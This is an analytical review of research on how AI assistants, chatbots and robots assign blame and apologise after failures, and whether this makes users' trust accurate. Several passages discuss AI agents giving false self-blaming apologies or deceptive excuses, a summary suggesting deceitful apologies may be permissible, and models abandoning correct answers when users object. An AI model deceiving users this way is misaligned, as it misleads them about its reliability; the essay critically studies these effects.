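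Third-party blame probably worked in the car but not in the shop because it protected different parties. In the car, talking about the road spared drivers criticism of their own behaviour. In the shop, the assistant had made the error, so talking about engineers looked like an attempt to escape responsibility. Customers may also see little difference between an assistant and the people who built it. The type of agent could matter too, since Mahmood and colleagues cite evidence that people respond better to explanations that blame outside causes when the agent seems like a machine than when it seems human.

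The experiments with roads and engineers give little idea of how people would judge an assistant that says "The calendar service only returned one meeting with Sam". That statement excuses the assistant, but it may well be true.

### Self-blame compared with no blame

These experiments better support advising agents not to accuse the user than the broader conclusion researchers and designers often draw, that agents should take the blame. Pepper, Sam and the robot in Groom and colleagues' study always blamed somebody, so the experiments don't show how people would rate a reply that blamed no one. If people give a self-blaming agent 4 points and an accusing one 3, a blame-free reply might score 3.5, 4 or 4.5, and self-blame would be the better choice only if it scored 3.5.

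Mahmood and colleagues' shopping task is one of the few that included a neutral reply. Participants found the serious, self-blaming assistant significantly more likeable than the one that didn't apologise, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.041). Perceived intelligence, satisfaction with how the assistant handled the error and willingness to use it again were not significantly higher. A difference on one of four measures is weak support for apologising, especially as the apology also explained the error.

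Nass describes a similar comparison with a telephone system for shopping at Amazon, which often misheard callers. The system blamed itself, nobody or the caller. His candidate wordings included "This system failed to recognize what you said", "Please repeat" and "Please speak more clearly". He concluded that to be liked, a system should be "modest or neutral", so self-blame had no special advantage over blaming nobody in making the system liked.

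He also concluded that a system should be "arrogant" to seem intelligent. He links this to people finding critics unpleasant but clever. However, according to Buchholz and colleagues' summary, people in Groom and colleagues' experiment thought the accusing robot less competent. Sam's accusations made no clear difference to its perceived competence. The tasks may explain the disagreement. A caller can believe that a phone system is right about their mumbling, whereas someone teaching a robot has just watched it fail.

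The failures in these studies also had minor consequences. Nobody who played with Pepper lost more than a chance at a gift card, and the shoppers in Mahmood and colleagues' study didn't have to wear the wrong bow. An apology may be enough to put people in a good mood after a lost game, but someone who has missed a flight because an assistant moved the wrong meeting might care more about whether it will happen again. Participants also experienced each kind of blame in only one session, so these studies can't show whether people would still welcome an apology the twentieth time.

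### Explanations and excuses

Some of the appeal of self-blame may come from the explanation that accompanies it. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, separated the two to some extent by having a chatbot apologise every time and varying what else it said. Their 162 participants read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a user called Alice, then chose between pairs of apologies. In one conversation, it gave the wrong time for a reservation. The three apologies were:

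- **Rote:** "I'm sorry", followed by the right time.
- **Explanatory:** the same, with "It looks like I didn't account for the time zone difference".
- **Empathic:** "I'm so sorry", with a remark that the mix-up might have caused confusion and inconvenience.

People clearly preferred the explanatory apology here, followed by the empathic one, and liked the rote one least. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who liked problem-solving and was interested in engineering, and people preferred the empathic apology. The explanatory apology mentioned biases in the chatbot's training data, which some readers took as an attempt to blame something else. In the last conversation, the chatbot invented a research paper, and people had no statistically clear favorite among the apologies.

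A causal explanation can sound like an excuse even when it comes with an apology. Of the reasons people gave for rejecting explanatory apologies, 12% were that the chatbot was making excuses or shifting blame. "I didn't account for the time zone difference" avoids this better than a remark about training data because it still attributes the error to the chatbot. When people chose the explanatory apology, about half of their reasons were praise for the explanation itself, and another 7% were about learning how to improve future conversations.

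Ashktorab and colleagues also asked for comments on the mistakes themselves. Some people traced them to the user, for example because the input was unclear:

| Mistake | Comments that blamed the user's input or behaviour |
|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | 11.8% |
| Biased career advice | 10.3% |
| Invented research paper | 4.1% |

The chatbot never blamed Alice, so these people saw a cause that none of the apologies mentioned. They were a minority and, like Banks's interviewees, they were judging somebody else. It's also hard to see what Alice did wrong in the conversation about careers, unless they thought she should have mentioned engineering sooner. Still, when a chatbot takes all the blame in an apology, not everyone will agree with it.

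Every reply in the study included an apology, and Alice always ended by thanking the chatbot, so the study shows which apology people like to read after a successful correction. Some participants complained that the longer apologies had unnecessary detail, and brevity accounted for 61% of the reasons for choosing the rote apology. Ashktorab and colleagues suspect that in some situations people would rather have no apology.

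### Taking blame that isn't deserved

If false self-blame does please people, an assistant could gain goodwill by saying "my mistake" after every breakdown, but this would often be a lie.

Such a lie can do practical harm because users need to know what to expect next time. Briggs's *Blame, What is it Good For?* illustrates this from the robot's side. A delivery robot gives packages to a helpful colleague called Bob, and one never arrives. Bob might have forgotten it or lacked access to a secure office. If he forgot, the robot should hesitate to give him anything urgent. If he had no access, it only needs to avoid giving him deliveries to restricted areas. The robot couldn't choose between these responses from a single figure for how much Bob is to blame.

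Users are in the same position when an assistant fails. If it says "my mistake" when the user left out a time, the user might stop trusting it with meetings instead of just adding the time.

False apologies also make true ones less informative. Imagine that an assistant causes half of all breakdowns, and that it apologises for 90% of those but only 10% of the others. An apology then raises the chance that the assistant was at fault from 50% to 90%. If it apologises for 80% of the breakdowns it didn't cause, an apology raises the chance to just 53%:

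0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

Users who notice this will reasonably start to ignore its apologies. Briggs makes a similar point about honesty in general. In his model, a listener adopts a belief only if they consider the speaker honest, so people will stop responding to a robot that repeatedly raises false alarms, even when the danger is real. An agent that considers only the next rating would miss this loss of trust, because it appears in later conversations.

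Unnecessary apologies can be ordinary good manners. Mahmood and colleagues cite research by Brooks, Dai and Schweitzer in which people trusted someone more after a superfluous apology, such as one for the rain. The apology showed concern, and nobody thought the speaker had caused the weather. This is a fair defence of an assistant that says "I'm sorry about the mix-up", but not of one that says "I confused the two meetings" when it didn't, because the user may believe that false claim.

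Another reply is that complete honesty can be unkind or even dangerous. Jonsson and colleagues argue that people don't always want to hear about their mistakes, and that discretion sometimes works better. A driver who is angry at the car may well be less safe. But to be discreet, the car only has to leave out the accusation. The version that worked best, "These curves require slow speed", did this without falsely admitting fault.

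False self-blame might also be harmless when everyone can see that it's false. Van der Hoorn and colleagues' players could see the scores, so they could take Pepper's confession as a courtesy or a joke. The researchers suggest that blaming the wrong partner may even have been fun. Users of a calendar assistant usually can't see what its search returned, so a false "I picked one without asking" would mislead them.

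An assistant seldom has to choose between lying and accusing the user, because it can leave fault out of its reply. Briggs holds that an agent has to judge separately whether blame is valid and whether it is appropriate to voice it. An assistant can therefore conclude that a user was careless without saying so.

An assistant that avoids assigning blame still needs to word its messages carefully. Briggs cites an experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which people rated "X is not done yet" as ruder than a direct order to do X, apparently because it sounded like a complaint. "The request did not include a time" might have the same effect.

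## Does taking the blame make users' trust more accurate?

An agent that takes the blame for a failure often wins back some trust, although in some experiments blaming an outside cause works better. Hardly any of these experiments checked whether the agent deserved the trust it got back.

Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, define trust repair as a system's attempt to increase a person's trust after a failure has lowered it. By that definition, a repair succeeds whenever trust goes up, though calibrating trust may require lowering it. Pak and Rovira define over-trust as trusting an unreliable system too much, and under-trust as distrusting a reliable one. A user can both over-trust and under-trust the same assistant.

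### An assistant that handles some requests better than others

In this invented example, an assistant gets 80% of clear requests right and 40% of ambiguous ones, and receives equal numbers of each, so it succeeds 60% of the time overall. A user who learns only that it sometimes errs may expect a 60% success rate on every request, which is 20 points too low for clear requests and 20 points too high for ambiguous ones.

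Suppose a gracious apology then raises the user's expectation to 70% for everything. It's now 10 points too low for clear requests and 30 points too high for ambiguous ones, so the average error is still 20 points. The same is true of any single expectation t between 40% and 80%:

[(80 − t) + (t − 40)] / 2 = 20

Within that range, a reply that only makes the user more or less trusting in general can't reduce the error. The user has to learn to expect different things from the two kinds of request.

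This affects what the user should check. Suppose checking a result takes one minute and always prevents the harm from an error, while a missed error wastes three minutes of the user's time. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is above one in three.

| Success rate the user expects | What they check | Minutes lost per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for everything | Everything | 100 |
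| 70% for everything | Nothing | 120 |
| 80% if clear, 40% if ambiguous | Ambiguous requests only | 80 |

The apology restored some trust and cost this user 20 minutes. On a questionnaire, it would have looked like a success.

### What each reply would teach this user

The agent made the Friday mistake on an ambiguous request. The table lists the four kinds of reply to the mistake, plus a version of the self-blaming reply that also states the cause.

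| Reply | What the user could learn | What they might still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, that was my mistake." | The assistant makes mistakes and admits them | They expect the same success rate for both kinds of request |
| "Sorry, I picked one of two matching meetings without asking." | It guesses when a request fits two things | Not much, if they can recognise such requests |
| "You didn't say which of your two Friday meetings with Sam you meant." | Ambiguous requests go wrong | They may expect clear requests always to work |
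| "The calendar service only returned one meeting with Sam." | If true, repeated names cause trouble | If false, they distrust the calendar service and overlook the guessing |
| "You have two meetings with Sam on Friday, at 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. Which one should move?" | The request fitted two meetings | They may expect the assistant to ask every time |

The user-blaming reply would calibrate users' trust better than the bare apology, because it separates ambiguous requests from clear ones. But it suggests that the assistant is reliable as long as the user is careful, even though the assistant in this example still fails on one clear request in five. The drawback of the blame-free reply is that users may check less once they have seen the assistant ask a question.

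Knowing both success rates helps only if the user can tell which kind of request they just sent. Someone who has forgotten the 10 a.m. meeting will think "my Friday meeting with Sam" is clear. They could still use a simpler rule, such as checking the result whenever a request involves somebody they meet often.

### Errors and deliberate choices

Psychologists call an attribution internal when an agent places the cause of a failure in itself, and external when it places the cause anywhere else. A reply that blames the agent is internal, and a reply that blames the user or a third party is external, although blaming the user affects them very differently from blaming a third party.

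Much of the research on machines builds on studies of people. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (Chen, Luo and Yin, 2025) cites a 2006 experiment by Peter Kim and colleagues as a reason to expect self-blame to work. In it, 189 college students played a manager deciding whether to hire an accountant who had misfiled a tax return for a previous employer. An apology that accepted the blame repaired trust better than one that blamed an outside cause when the misfiling was a matter of competence, but worse when it was a matter of integrity.

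The usual explanation is that people don't read much into a single lapse of competence, since able people slip up too, but take a single dishonest act as strong evidence of a dishonest character. Admitting incompetence therefore damages trust only slightly and suggests that the person will improve, whereas admitting dishonesty damages it badly. If this explanation is right, an assistant that misreads a request should take the blame, because misreading is a lapse of competence.

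Some failures fall between incompetence and dishonesty. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, had people follow a partner, either a robot or a virtual human, through a simulated military mission. After the team ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining an error repaired people's view of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a choice repaired only their view of its ability. The results were similar for robots and virtual humans.

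A calendar assistant can fail through an error ("I didn't see the second meeting") or a choice ("I saw both and picked one to save you a question"). If the findings of Kox and colleagues carry over, the second reply will restore less trust. But users need that reply more, because it lets them know the assistant may guess again. A developer who cared only about restoring trust would have a reason to make the assistant describe its choices as errors.

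### How human the agent seems

In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021), Kim and Song gave 193 people an AI adviser in a stock-market game with 40 investment choices. After the adviser had let them down, it apologised and blamed either itself or an outside cause. Blaming itself repaired trust better when the adviser seemed human, and blaming an outside cause repaired trust better when it seemed like a machine. Perhaps people judge a human-like agent partly by its manners but mostly want a machine to work, so they take a machine's self-blame as evidence that it doesn't.

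Users' beliefs about AI may matter too. *I Believe AI Can Learn from the Error. Or Can It Not?* (2023) used a similar game with 150 people to compare those who were led to see an AI's abilities as fixed with those who saw them as improvable. Trust recovered most when people saw the abilities as fixed and the AI blamed an outside cause. That makes sense, since people who think an AI can't improve will expect more mistakes if it blames itself.

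Chen and colleagues found a different pattern among 512 people in China. Participants read an invented conversation in which an AI doctor gave advice about fish oil that conflicted with what they already knew. It then blamed either itself, for retrieving inaccurate information, or the user, for not providing enough. Half the participants saw a human-looking doctor, and half saw an ordinary ChatGPT window. These are their average trust ratings afterwards, on a seven-point scale:

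| | Human-looking doctor | Ordinary chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed itself | 4.01 | 3.96 |
| Blamed the user | 4.06 | 3.49 |

Three of the four ratings are nearly the same. A gap of 0.05 points hardly supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that a human-looking doctor does better to blame an outside cause. The evidence is clearer that people disliked being blamed by a plain chat window.

Tone had a similar effect. When the AI blamed the user, it scored 3.54 if its advice was calm and factual and 3.99 if it was warm and sympathetic. When it blamed itself, it scored about 4 with either tone. So the overall advantage of self-blame (3.99 against 3.77) comes largely from people's dislike of an impersonal system that accuses them. Like the experiments with Pepper and Sam, this one had no blame-free reply for comparison.

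Trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 after the failure, then rose to 3.88 after the reply, recovering about a third of the loss. It's impossible to tell whether that recovery was too small or too large, because participants had seen one piece of bad advice from an AI whose success rate was unknown.

Chen and colleagues in one place report Kim and Song's result backwards, saying that the human-like agent did better when it blamed an outside cause. This error makes the two studies look more consistent than they are.

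### Ratings and behaviour

People may rely on an agent more without reporting more trust in it. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of a 2026 study with the same title, describes two experiments in which people estimated weights or scored attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave accurate estimates at first, then made a large error. Afterwards it said nothing, only apologised, or apologised and blamed either itself or an outside cause.

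The study measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own first estimate towards the adviser's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 70 kg, hears 80 kg from the AI and settles on 78 kg, the weight they give the AI's advice is 0.8. After the AI erred and apologised, this weight fell by 0.45 on average, compared with 0.34 for a human expert. With a fall of 0.45, the person in this example would settle on 73.5 kg instead.

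A simple apology from the AI restored neither people's reliance on its advice nor their confidence in it. When people judged weights, blaming an outside cause restored more reliance than self-blame did. Giving a cause had no significant effect on reliance when they judged attractiveness, or on confidence. A study using only a questionnaire would therefore have missed the effect on reliance for weights.

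The wording of the two apologies complicates the result. In the self-blaming version, the AI said its tool didn't yet support certain features of the image. In the version that blamed an external cause, it said the information fed into it had not included similar images. Many users would regard both as limits of the AI. Chen and colleagues counted an AI's retrieval of inaccurate information as an internal cause, and their external cause was the user. Mahmood and colleagues' shopping assistants blamed engineers, another kind of external cause, and users responded badly. Studies that use "external" in such different ways may not conflict as much as their summaries suggest.

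The excuse about missing images could improve calibration if it's true, because people could then be more careful with unusual pictures. If it's false, it restores reliance without good reason. OwnYourAI's summary nevertheless says deceitful apologies might be permissible in some cases, such as when a navigation aid needs to keep its users calm, but a calm driver who wrongly trusts the directions may still end up in the wrong place.

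Two studies on customer service also found a gap between ratings and behaviour. In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) had 357 people use a shopping agent that either misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all. The agent then apologised, asked a question, explained its interpretation, offered alternatives or made no repair. Every repair except the question raised trust compared with no repair.

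Konopka and Wiesche's follow-up had 261 participants. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, human-like repairs and explanatory ones restored reported trust about equally, but explanations led significantly more people to keep using the agent. An illustration on the university's page shows an explanation with a number beside each word for how much it counted, such as +0.78 for "Jeans" and −0.13 for "Cap". A customer who had written about a missing cap could see from these numbers where the agent went wrong.

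The question in the illustration is "Could you please point out where I made an error?" This asks the user to diagnose the failure, so questions such as "Which meeting should move?" may not perform as poorly.

Continued use is closer to reliance than a trust rating is, but more use isn't always better. A customer who keeps using an agent that usually misunderstands them may just be wasting time. Ashktorab and colleagues instead measured which apology people preferred, and people may prefer an apology that affects neither their trust nor their behaviour.

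### Repeated failures

An apology may be enough to make somebody try again after one failure, but after the fifth it may only remind them of the previous four. Pak and Rovira explain this by treating trust repair as persuasion, which can work in two ways. If a message contains real information and people have the time and motivation to consider it, its content may change their minds. If it only expresses regret, they may accept it at face value.

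Pak and Rovira predict that trust restored by information will last and grow stronger with repetition, while trust restored by regret won't last long and will weaken with repeated apologies. They base these predictions mainly on research into how people persuade each other. They also argue that users who are tired, busy or not very interested will be more likely to respond to regret than to an explanation. Explaining a mistake to a busy user may therefore do little to restore trust.

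Users can sometimes work out for themselves what an apology leaves unexplained. Pak and Rovira imagine a self-driving car that swerves and apologises without saying why. If the passenger sees the pothole it avoided, the bare apology may work as well as an explanation. Similarly, a user who opens the calendar and sees two meetings with Sam could work out what "my mistake" referred to.

In the invented example, a user who made ten clear requests and ten ambiguous ones would see, on average, two of the clear requests fail and six of the ambiguous ones. If the assistant gave the same apology after every failure, the user would know only that 8 of 20 requests had failed, which gives the misleading average success rate of 60%. If it named the cause each time, the user could sort the failures into two groups and notice that one was three times as large.

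*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) cites work finding that neither apologies, denials, explanations nor promises fully restored trust after repeated failures. An agent that keeps failing shouldn't regain all of its users' trust, because the failures are good evidence that it is unreliable. If users had returned to their original level of trust after these replies, they would have been disregarding that evidence.

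### Early and late failures

When a failure happens can also matter. In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) had 257 people complete three banking or insurance tasks with a prototype chatbot. The chatbot failed on the first, second or third task, or on none. Half the participants had high-stakes tasks, such as reporting an unknown transaction, and half had low-stakes ones, such as scheduling payments. At the end, all participants rated their overall trust on a seven-point scale.

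| When the chatbot failed | High-stakes tasks | Low-stakes tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| First task | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Second task | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Third task | 3.3 | 3.7 |

In the last three rows, every participant had seen the chatbot fail one of three tasks, but those who had seen it fail more recently trusted it less. Their overall trust therefore depended on more than its success rate. The stakes made no significant difference.

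Earlier research suggests that errors at the start do more damage than later ones, because first impressions persist. Both findings could be true, because Følstad and colleagues took their final measurement within minutes of the last task, when a failure on it was still fresh. A bad first impression might matter more to people who use an agent for weeks.

Participants also rated the chatbot separately on each task. Those who had high-stakes tasks and saw it fail the first one rated it 1.1 on that task and 6.1 on the next, which it handled properly. This suggests that people can hold different views of what a chatbot can do in different cases, which is encouraging for calibration. But they gave these ratings straight after each task, so they may have been reporting what had just happened. The ratings don't show what they would expect from the same two tasks a week later.

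The chatbot replied to failures in the same way in every group, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of blame. The replies were also only partly self-blaming. The chatbot apologised for not understanding the question, but then asked the user to try different words and to "keep questions brief and to the point". The researchers had programmed it to fail whatever the user wrote, so a user who followed the advice would have learned that even short questions fail.

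### Chatbots that correct themselves

So far, the agent has replied after somebody noticed a failure, but it could also find and correct its own error unprompted. Sen and Lee tested this with a chatbot called Drew, which made small talk with 120 people about food and how their day was going. Drew then made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, either Drew, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a webpage corrected the claim.

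| Who corrected the claim | Drop in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All figures are in points on seven-point scales. The differences in belief were not significant, so people learned the correct fact about equally well from all three. But they rated Drew as significantly more trustworthy and expert when it corrected itself.

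Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. The data support a narrower claim, that participants rated Drew as more trustworthy when it corrected itself than when somebody else corrected it. Participants rated Drew only at the end, and no group talked to a version of Drew that made no error, so Drew may have lost some credibility in all three groups.

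It is unclear whether the extra trust is deserved. Drew made the same false claim in every group, which counts against a higher rating for expertise. But an agent that catches its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't. One participant said that knowing Drew could correct misinformation made them more confident in it. This is reasonable if Drew catches most of its errors, but participants couldn't judge how often it does from one scripted correction.

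Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, 20 of them false, and later corrects five of the false ones. The other 95 claims still include 15 false ones, or about 16%. A user who assumes the chatbot corrects all its errors will trust those 95 claims too much. Seeing the corrections may make this user's trust less accurate than that of someone who saw none.

A correction can also be wrong. In Alnasser and colleagues' test, language models sometimes dropped correct answers when users objected, which would look much like an honest correction to the user. Sen and Lee tested only accurate corrections. They found that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their belief more when Drew made the correction. They found no such link for Dr. Kerry or the webpage. If closeness makes people more willing to accept a chatbot's corrections, it might also make them more willing to accept mistaken ones.

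Sen and Lee tested a single error in a conversation that lasted about 15 minutes. A chatbot that corrects itself several times a day might seem honest, unreliable or both.

### Comparing trust with accuracy

An experiment can show whether a reply makes users' trust more accurate only if the researchers know how accurate the agent is. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) come closest to such a test in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*. They had 300 people judge whether a simulated AI had correctly identified shapes or animals, some familiar, such as a cat, and others obscure or invented. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% in the third.

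Between the second and third phases, the AI either said nothing, apologised, denied that it was at fault, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. Trust recovered most after the update message, ending up higher than in the first phase. The apology did significantly better than the denial, but not significantly better than saying nothing. The denial did worst, and some participants found it deceptive because they had seen the mistakes themselves.

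The AI was equally accurate in the third phase whatever it had said, so its message changed people's trust independently of its accuracy. It's unclear which group trusted the AI the right amount, because participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale and no one knows what rating an AI that is right 80% of the time should get. The update message also gave people a good reason to expect improvement, and the AI did improve. If its accuracy had stayed at 20%, the same message would probably have caused over-trust, at least at first.

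Pareek and colleagues also recorded whether people accepted each identification. When the AI had just identified a familiar item correctly, the odds that they would accept its next answer about an unfamiliar one were about 1.6 times as high. This is sensible if the AI is about equally good at both. But it would mislead users of the assistant in the first invented example, because success on clear requests would encourage them to trust it on ambiguous ones. Pareek and colleagues warn that this habit can lead to unwarranted trust or distrust when accuracy differs between kinds of task.

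Even with this habit, people were right about whether the AI had correctly identified an unfamiliar item only about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. For familiar items, they were right at least 90% of the time. The 50% figure combines all five messages and all three phases, so it can't show whether an apology made people's judgements more accurate than a denial did.

Explanations might do more to make users' trust accurate. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues note that earlier research suggested explanations might help people detect inaccurate outputs. Their own study examines how a system's accuracy affects both trust and trusting behaviour. If explanations do help, that would be evidence for giving users information rather than for taking the blame.

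None of these experiments gave users an assistant that was better at one kind of request than another and then tested whether a reply brought their trust closer to its success rate on each kind. Such a test would need to vary who the reply blames separately from what information it gives. Researchers could then show people new requests, ask how likely the assistant was to get each one right, and record which results they checked.

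## Do people learn more from a failure when they are not blamed for it?

A user can learn two things from a breakdown. They may learn about the subject of the task, as when a chemistry student finds out how to convert units. They may also learn how the assistant works and what they need to tell it, such as the time of a meeting when someone has two in one day.

Most experiments on blame and learning measured only knowledge of the subject. They give little reason to think people learn more just because nobody blames them. Beginners got further in a programming game when its robot blamed itself, and polite tutors helped some weaker students. But giving people the right answer or the rule behind it probably matters more than softening the wording.

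### A robot that can't write its own code

In *Personifying programming tool feedback improves novice programmers' learning*, Lee and Ko (2011) tested self-blame with a game about a robot called Gidget, which has to clean up a chemical spill. In each level, the player repairs a faulty program that Gidget has written. In a later edition, for example, the first program tells Gidget to "scan ketten" instead of "scan kitten". Players learn a small programming language, which they also use to give Gidget instructions, so the game involves both kinds of learning.

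Lee and Ko suspected that beginners take terse error messages as a sign of personal failure, and that they would be more motivated if the computer took the blame. They recruited players on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the 116 who had never programmed. Half played with an impersonal Gidget and half with one that blamed itself. Lee (2015), in *Teaching and Engaging with Debugging Puzzles*, describes the differences:

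| | Impersonal Gidget | Self-blaming Gidget |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown command | "Unknown command, so skipping to next step." | "I don't know what this is", followed by the same news |
| Missing object | A notice headed "ERROR", stating that nothing has that name | "I couldn't find anything to ask by that name." |
| Gidget's picture | A screen with no face and a large stop icon for errors | A robot whose expression changed |
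| Player's picture | A satellite dish | One of three characters, which the player chose |
| Error sound | Like an operating system's alert for a critical error | Gentler |

Players earned 40 cents for the first level and 10 cents for each one after that, and could quit at any time. Those with the self-blaming Gidget completed a median of five levels, significantly more than the others' median of two. About 29% of them stopped after the first level, compared with 41% of the others. The self-blaming Gidget's players were also more likely to agree that they had wanted to help Gidget succeed, but they didn't report enjoying the game significantly more.

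The experiment can't show that self-blame caused any of this, because the tone, sounds and pictures changed along with it. Neither version blamed the player, so the results also don't show what effect blaming the player would have had.

The pictures are a serious rival explanation for the self-blaming Gidget's success, some of which may have come from its face. In a second experiment in Lee's dissertation, 121 people played versions of the game in which Gidget handled coloured blocks, insects or animals. People whose version had animals completed more levels, although the change had nothing to do with blame.

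### Levels completed and lessons learned

Lee and Ko counted the levels players completed but didn't test what they remembered afterwards, so the study didn't directly measure learning. Players who completed five levels had met more commands than those who stopped after two, but someone who stopped may have understood both levels perfectly and not wanted to spend ten minutes earning another 10 cents.

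Lee treats the number of levels completed as a measure of engagement, but also infers that the self-blaming group learned commands more efficiently, because it completed more levels and its total playing time was not significantly different. This inference is weak. The two groups took about equally long over each level they completed. The self-blaming group also played for 50.1 minutes on average and the other group for 39.4, and with only 58 people per group and very uneven playing times, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The simplest interpretation is that both groups worked at the same speed but more people in the self-blaming group kept going.

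Later accounts of the experiment exaggerated its results. *Debugging games* (Ko, 2016), a set of slides for a talk, cites the 2011 paper for the claim that players "play twice as long and repair defects twice as fast" when Gidget has a face and uses personal pronouns. Players of that version in fact played about 27% longer on average, and their time per level did not differ significantly, though they completed at least twice as many levels.

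Lee later tested whether the game teaches programming. Sixty beginners took a 24-question test before and after either playing Gidget, following an online Python course, or designing their own Gidget levels. Each question had five possible answers, so pure guessing would give a score of about 5.

| Activity | Median score before | Median score after |
|---|---|---|
| Python course | 5 | 12 |
| Gidget game | 5 | 10 |
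| Designing levels | 5.5 | 5 |

Gidget players needed about half as much time as those who took the course. This is good evidence that the game teaches something, but the comparison did not test the effect of self-blame, because none of the three groups played with an impersonal Gidget.

### Attention and self-regard

The usual explanation for why blame might hinder learning is that it makes people think about themselves instead of the task. This explanation comes largely from Kluger and DeNisi's *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a review that combined 607 measured effects of feedback. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in more than a third of cases.

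Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback can direct attention to the details of a task, to the motivation to do it, or to the self. In their data, feedback was less effective the closer it brought attention to the self. An agent that replies "That day has two meetings with Sam" would keep the user's attention on the calendar, while one that replies "You keep leaving things out" would turn it to the user's competence. By the same reasoning, a long apology could also distract the user, since it contains no more information about the calendar than an accusation does.

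The Gidget experiment has one hint of such an effect. Players with the impersonal robot more often ran their programs a line at a time, which skipped some of its messages, so they may have paid less attention to what it wrote. But this was the only significant result among Lee's 12 comparisons of how players ran their programs. If the comparisons were independent and the two versions of the robot made no difference, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 46%.

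More direct evidence seemed to come from Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), which reported five studies with 1,674 people. In one task, people guessed which of two invented symbols meant "animal" and then heard whether they were right. Either message gave away the answer, since there were only two symbols. Later they had to say which of the same two symbols meant a non-living object. People who had heard that they were wrong did worse on this test. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that failure threatens people's egos and makes them tune out.

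If people learn more from a failure when they are not blamed for it, a less personal message should help. Gok and Fyfe (2022), in *Learning from Failure with Self vs Task Focused Feedback*, tested this by replacing "You answered this question incorrect!" with "The answer was incorrect!" They made the same change to the messages for correct answers. The table gives average scores on the later test.

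| | 203 students | 324 online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Heard they were right | 94% | 73% |
| Heard they were wrong | 72% | 65% |
| Message about "you" | 81% | 73% |
| Message about "the answer" | 85% | 67% |

The wording made no significant difference in either experiment, and the small differences went in opposite directions. *Learning from failure* (2024), a set of six experiments with 1,306 people, also found that failure reduced learning whether the message was about "your answer" or "the answer".

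Gok and Fyfe also asked the online workers how far the first round had undermined their self-esteem. People told that their answers were all wrong did not report significantly more damage than people told that their answers were all correct. Average ratings were above 3 out of 5 in every group. It's odd for success to hurt self-esteem that much, so the question may not have measured what Gok and Fyfe intended.

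These messages were also very mild. Nobody could have known what an invented symbol meant, so a wrong guess wasn't embarrassing, and "You answered this question incorrect!" contains no reproach. An assistant that accuses someone of carelessness at their own job might do more harm.

### Were people learning less at all?

Another problem with the symbol task, according to *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, is that its scoring rewards people for ignoring the feedback after success and penalises them for ignoring it after failure. Suppose someone guesses that the left-hand symbol means "animal" and ignores the feedback. On the test, they'll say that the right-hand symbol is the non-living object. That counts as correct if their first guess was right and as wrong if it wasn't, although they learned nothing in either case.

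This could account for the whole gap among Gok and Fyfe's students. Imagine that both groups learned equally well, with every 100 answers dividing as follows:

| Kind of answer | Number | Correct after success? | Correct after failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person learned from the feedback | 66 | Yes | Yes |
| They ignored it and stuck to their first guess | 28 | Yes | No |
| They ignored it and switched | 6 | No | Yes |

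The scores would be 66 + 28 = 94% after success and 66 + 6 = 72% after failure, as in the experiment. The commentary also reports an experiment that produced the same kind of gap without giving people any feedback.

In their *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently"*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach respond that people would stick to their first guess only if they thought they should follow their intuition over new information, and that this doesn't apply to the original task. Neither argument much affects the comparison between "you" and "the answer", because both wordings were scored the same way.

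Stakes seem to affect how much people learn from failure more than pronouns do. In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) gave 260 people the symbol task. Half would earn 50 cents for each correct answer on the test. The others started with the full amount and would lose 50 cents for each wrong answer, so the same score paid the same in both groups. When the money was framed as a gain, people who had failed scored 1.23 standard deviations below those who had succeeded. The gap shrank to 0.26 and was not significant when the money was framed as a loss. Users of an assistant are often closer to the loss condition, since a failure may make them lose a meeting they already had.

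### Polite tutors

Teaching software offers a more realistic test than invented symbols. In *The Politeness Effect* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2005), students learned to use a factory simulation program. A hidden experimenter chose what help to give, and the tutoring software worded it either directly or politely. "Save the factory now" might become "Do you want to save the factory now?" The design drew on Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness.

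Wang and colleagues note that a tutor can avoid assigning responsibility, for example by replacing "You did not save your factory" with "The factory parameters need saving". But the polite messages in their experiment also offered choices and suggested working together, so the experiment did not test the removal of blame alone.

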